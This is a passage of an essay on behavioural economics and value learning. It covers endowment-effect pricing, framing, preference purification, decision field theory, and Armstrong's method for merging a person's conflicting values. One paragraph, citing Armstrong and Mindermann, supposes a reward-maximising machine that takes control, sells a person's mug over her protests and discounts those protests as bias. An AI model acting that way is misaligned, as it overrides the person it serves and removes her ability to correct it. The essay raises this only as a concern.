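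Older evidence on the independence axiom supports the same conclusion. Slovic and Tversky (1974) showed people the Allais paradox and arguments about which choice was rational. Participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument, but violations of the axiom persisted. Bayle and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse replicated this in 2024, using Savage's arguments for the axiom.

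How experimenters explain the axiom may influence the result. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which introduces axioms in the abstract before people choose, with Humphrey and Kruse's, which confronts people directly. It notes that both involve some "education" or "preaching". A choice made after a lesson is also made in a particular situation. If a different lesson would have led to a different choice, we need a reason to trust one choice more than the other.

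These findings suggest that people with circular preferences among the guilder payments might well call those preferences a mistake, while many cautious gamblers would keep theirs. We learn less from them about the mug owner, because none of the six axioms directly rules out her two prices, and nobody asked the participants whether an owner should charge more than she would have paid.

### Keeping the situation out of the utility

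Some economic models record the situation without putting it in the utility function. In *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein describe each choice by a set of options A and a frame f. A frame is information, such as the order of the options on a list, that affects a person's choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options.

For the mug owner, A might contain a mug and $5, and f might be whether the mug is already hers. Her two prices can be explained if a mug has a utility of 3, each dollar has a utility of 1, and she acts as if a mug were worth 4 more whenever she owns it. A utility function of possessions and ownership could contain the same numbers. Calling ownership a frame adds the claim that the extra 4 does her no good, so the friend who sold her mug for $5 did her a favour. Someone still has to decide what is irrelevant to a rational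 assessment, which is much the same problem as recognising a justifier under Broome's rule.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid this decision where they can. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they count x as better for a person than y only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. By this test, the mug is better for its owner than any sum below $3 and worse than any sum above $7. Her choices conflict between those prices, so the method doesn't determine whether selling at $5 is better for her than keeping the mug.

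This ranking can't be circular. Someone with circular preferences among the four guilder payments still has to take one when all four are on offer. The payment that beat it in a pair is also available then, so at least one of the four comparisons is not unanimous and is left out of the ranking.

However, the more her choices vary, the less an analyst can recommend using this method. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood her options. The analyst would value the mug at $3 after setting aside the owner's choices, or at $7 after setting aside the buyer's, but can't tell from the size of the gap which choices to discard.

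Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker go further and correct what people say. Their 2001 paper, *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, discusses von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility as applied to states of health. Full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. A patient with a chronic illness says what chance of a cure would make her indifferent between staying as she is and a treatment that either cures or kills her. If she says 90 percent, her present state gets a utility of 0.9.

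But if she takes her present health as her reference point, death is a loss and she gives it extra weight. Let u be the utility of her present state, and let losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Leaving aside a further correction for the way people misjudge probabilities, her answer means that

0.9 × (1 − u) = 0.1 × 2.25 × u,

so u is 0.8.

The difference could decide her treatment. Suppose a real treatment has an 85 percent chance of curing her and a 15 percent chance of killing her, so its expected utility is 0.85. She should refuse it if we use the uncorrected figure but accept it if we use the corrected one, although she has just said she would want at least a 90 percent chance of a cure.

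Bleichrodt and his colleagues recommend the correction only when nobody can go back to the patient and discuss her answers. In their experiment, the correction removed a discrepancy between two measurement methods that should have given the same utilities. This is good evidence that loss aversion and misjudged probabilities had influenced the answers, but it can't show that the patient is wrong to mind the loss. If she would regard dying from an optional treatment as especially bad, the correction removes something she cares about.

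### Whether there is a consistent person to recover

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object to this whole approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that economists who correct preferences imagine a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological errors keep from showing in behaviour, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent.

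A cafeteria customer might take cake when cake is at the front of the display and fruit when fruit is. If he knows what both taste like and what they do to his health, it is hard to say what error he is making. Infante and his colleagues imagine someone with ordinary human feelings but unlimited attention, memory and reasoning ability, and argue that this person's preferences could still vary with the display. Good reasoning can remove false beliefs and invalid inferences, but it need not make either food more attractive.

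This seems right about the cafeteria and probably about the mug. An owner can't work out by reasoning how much to mind parting with her mug, unless she has a false belief about how she will feel afterwards. The objection is weaker when someone has another aim that she recognises as her own. The traveller who pays more for a ticket with a longer description and the investor who takes the square root of each payment both want money, and both can find out by arithmetic that they are losing it. We can call that a mistake without assuming that they have a complete set of hidden preferences.

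The objection matters more when the adviser has the power to act. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine trying to maximise a person's reward function has a reason to take control whenever her own policy doesn't maximise it. If the machine treats her selling price as an error, it may sell the mug over her protests. If it has mistaken a value for a bias, her protests are evidence of the mistake, but it has a reason to discount them because it already treats her as biased.

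### Doing without a utility function

In the forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala questions whether people have utility functions in any useful sense. He accepts that some enormously complicated function could in principle represent a person's preferences, but recommends choosing models that are useful and whose assumptions rarely mislead us. By that standard, he thinks utility functions suit artificial agents that we want to be predictable and stable, but are a poor model of people. They don't explain where a preference came from, why it changes, or why people hesitate.

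He describes an alternative, decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. Suppose action A brings +200 in one event and −200 in another, while B brings −500 in the first event and +500 in the second. A person's attention moves back and forth between the events. Thinking about the first adds 700 to A's advantage over B, and thinking about the second subtracts 700. She acts when the accumulated advantage of one action reaches a threshold, which is higher for important decisions. She can therefore choose differently on different days even if the payoffs are the same.

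In the theory, past experience can also give one action a head start. A quick decision tends to favour the status quo, while longer deliberation gives a better option time to catch up. If a head start for keeping the mug were the only reason for the owner's high price, the price should fall when she has more time to think, but it need not fall if she minds the loss itself. Rewards and punishments also weigh more in the theory as an action gets closer, and punishments gain weight faster, so a kind of loss aversion can arise without any change in the payoffs.

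Sotala had come across the theory only two days earlier and didn't vouch for it. He noted that it still assumes the payoffs themselves never change, which he considers false.

One commenter asked why, if people have no utility functions, nobody on the forum had grown rich by offering them combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens. The commenter's own answer was that people suspect a trick and refuse clever bets. Another pointed out that microeconomics uses a simple model of rational choice to predict behaviour well, for example that higher prices reduce demand and rent controls cause shortages. Sotala conceded that thinking of people as having utility functions can sometimes be useful, as long as one remembers that this is a simplification.

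The success of microeconomics is less relevant to situation-dependent valuations than it looks. The simple model correctly predicts that as the price of mugs rises, more owners sell and fewer buyers buy. But these predictions hold whether or not owners and buyers value the mug equally, and a single utility of possessions fails to explain the difference between their valuations.

Sotala (2016) adds in a later paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, that a utility function fitted to choices leaves out conflicts within a person. In one task, children point to either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five. A function fitted to these choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats, and it seems safe to assume that they don't. Sotala also distinguishes wanting from liking, which depend on different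 brain processes, and suggests that things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want.

Sotala himself proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which we have received rewards, and that these concepts carry positive or negative feelings that vary with context. Values would then normally depend on the situation. Rats, for example, usually dislike very salty tastes, but both want and like them when their bodies are short of salt. The proposal easily accounts for hunger and thirst, but so does a utility function that includes the state of the body. Sotala's account has a greater advantage when people encounter something new. When aeroplanes arrived, American law had to decide whether owning land meant owning all the air above it, and just ranking the old options would not have helped. Sotala presents the definition as preliminary,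 and it doesn't yet separate the feelings that should guide a decision from those that mislead.

### Biases held as final values

Some people defend a supposed bias as one of the things they ultimately want. *Terminal Bias*, another forum post, describes meeting people who included risk aversion in their utility functions, and argues that they were wrong. Avoiding the worst case is easier than calculating expected utility and works well against clever opponents, which might explain why people evolved to do it. The post argues that someone who knows this history and a better method should stop valuing worst-case avoidance for its own sake.

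The post applies the same argument to justice. Suppose a man commits murder and a two-month course would reliably turn him into a decent citizen. If punishment matters only because it deters crime and protects people, the course may do better than a long prison sentence. But someone who values punishment for its own sake will still demand prison, and the author did not know how to answer such a person.

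Love also evolved, and there might be more efficient ways to achieve what it evolved for. The author was unwilling to give up love for that reason, and recognised that someone defending punishment could say the same about punishment. A preference's history therefore can't be enough to make it a bias. The post ends by placing biases and values on a continuum, based on how important they are to a person and how much they undermine everything else she values.

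A commenter objected that love had undermined their other values by leading them to make career sacrifices, which they didn't regret. The author replied that every value uses up time and money, whereas a bias damages a person's ability to decide how to spend them. The distinction is useful, but nobody in the discussion knew how to measure the damage. The mug owner who turns down $5 forgoes money but keeps something she is attached to, while the person who pays a fee for each swap around a circle of guilder payments loses money and ends with the payment she started with.

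Part of the disagreement was about words. Another commenter pointed out that economists call a person risk-averse if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, as it is for anyone whose utility is the square root of her wealth. The utility of money already accounts for that kind of risk aversion, which involves no mistake. The dispute concerns only any caution beyond that, which Buchak would build into the rule of choice and Schwarz into the outcomes.

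### Building one function from conflicting values

Although people lack consistent preferences, Armstrong proposes in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* that an AI system should construct a single function from a person's conflicting values. He wants the result to be adequate rather than elegant. It should avoid outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and it should give each strong value a strong influence unless her other values weigh firmly against it.

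His example is a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The system collects statements that he might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon". For each statement, it estimates a weight, based on how strongly he holds it, and an endorsement, based on how far the statement supports a particular reward. It multiplies each reward by the weights and endorsements that support it and adds up the results. If bacon gets 0.4 and slimness gets 0.6, the man's reward function is 0.4 × bacon + 0.6 × slimness. The evidence for the weights includes his eating bacon, his sadness when he gains weight, and his attempts to keep away from bacon. Interpreting this evidence requires normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

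People can also have values about their other values. If the man believes that short-term desires matter less, that belief lowers the weight on his desire for bacon. Such judgements can refer to each other in circles, so Armstrong averages over all the orders in which they could take effect.

The same method would give the mug owner a price between those implied by the two accounts of her. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to her and her reluctance to part with it is worth another $4, but she also thinks that what she happens to own should influence her less. If that belief halves the weight on her reluctance, keeping the mug is worth $3 + ½ × $4 = $5 under the function. The friend who sold it for $5 then did her neither good nor harm. This result depends entirely on the weight of one half, which can't be inferred from her two prices.

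Some values don't exist until someone asks about them. A man may have no opinion about liposuction, but he will come to oppose it if a description of it begins "lazy people can cheat by" and not if it begins "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong suggests using the average weight the man would give this value over many possible futures in which he thinks about the matter and his views develop without undue influence. Armstrong admits that defining those futures is a critical problem he hasn't solved. It is hard because any description of liposuction needs some opening wording, and that wording can influence the man's view.

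An average can also fail to fit the person it describes. If the man is equally likely to end up giving some value a weight of 0 or 1, the system will use one half, and he will disagree with it either way. Some people would also reject any function computed for them by a machine, just because a machine computed it. Armstrong suggests that the system may as well ignore this objection if it applies equally to every function, but can weigh it like any other value if it is stronger for some functions than for others.
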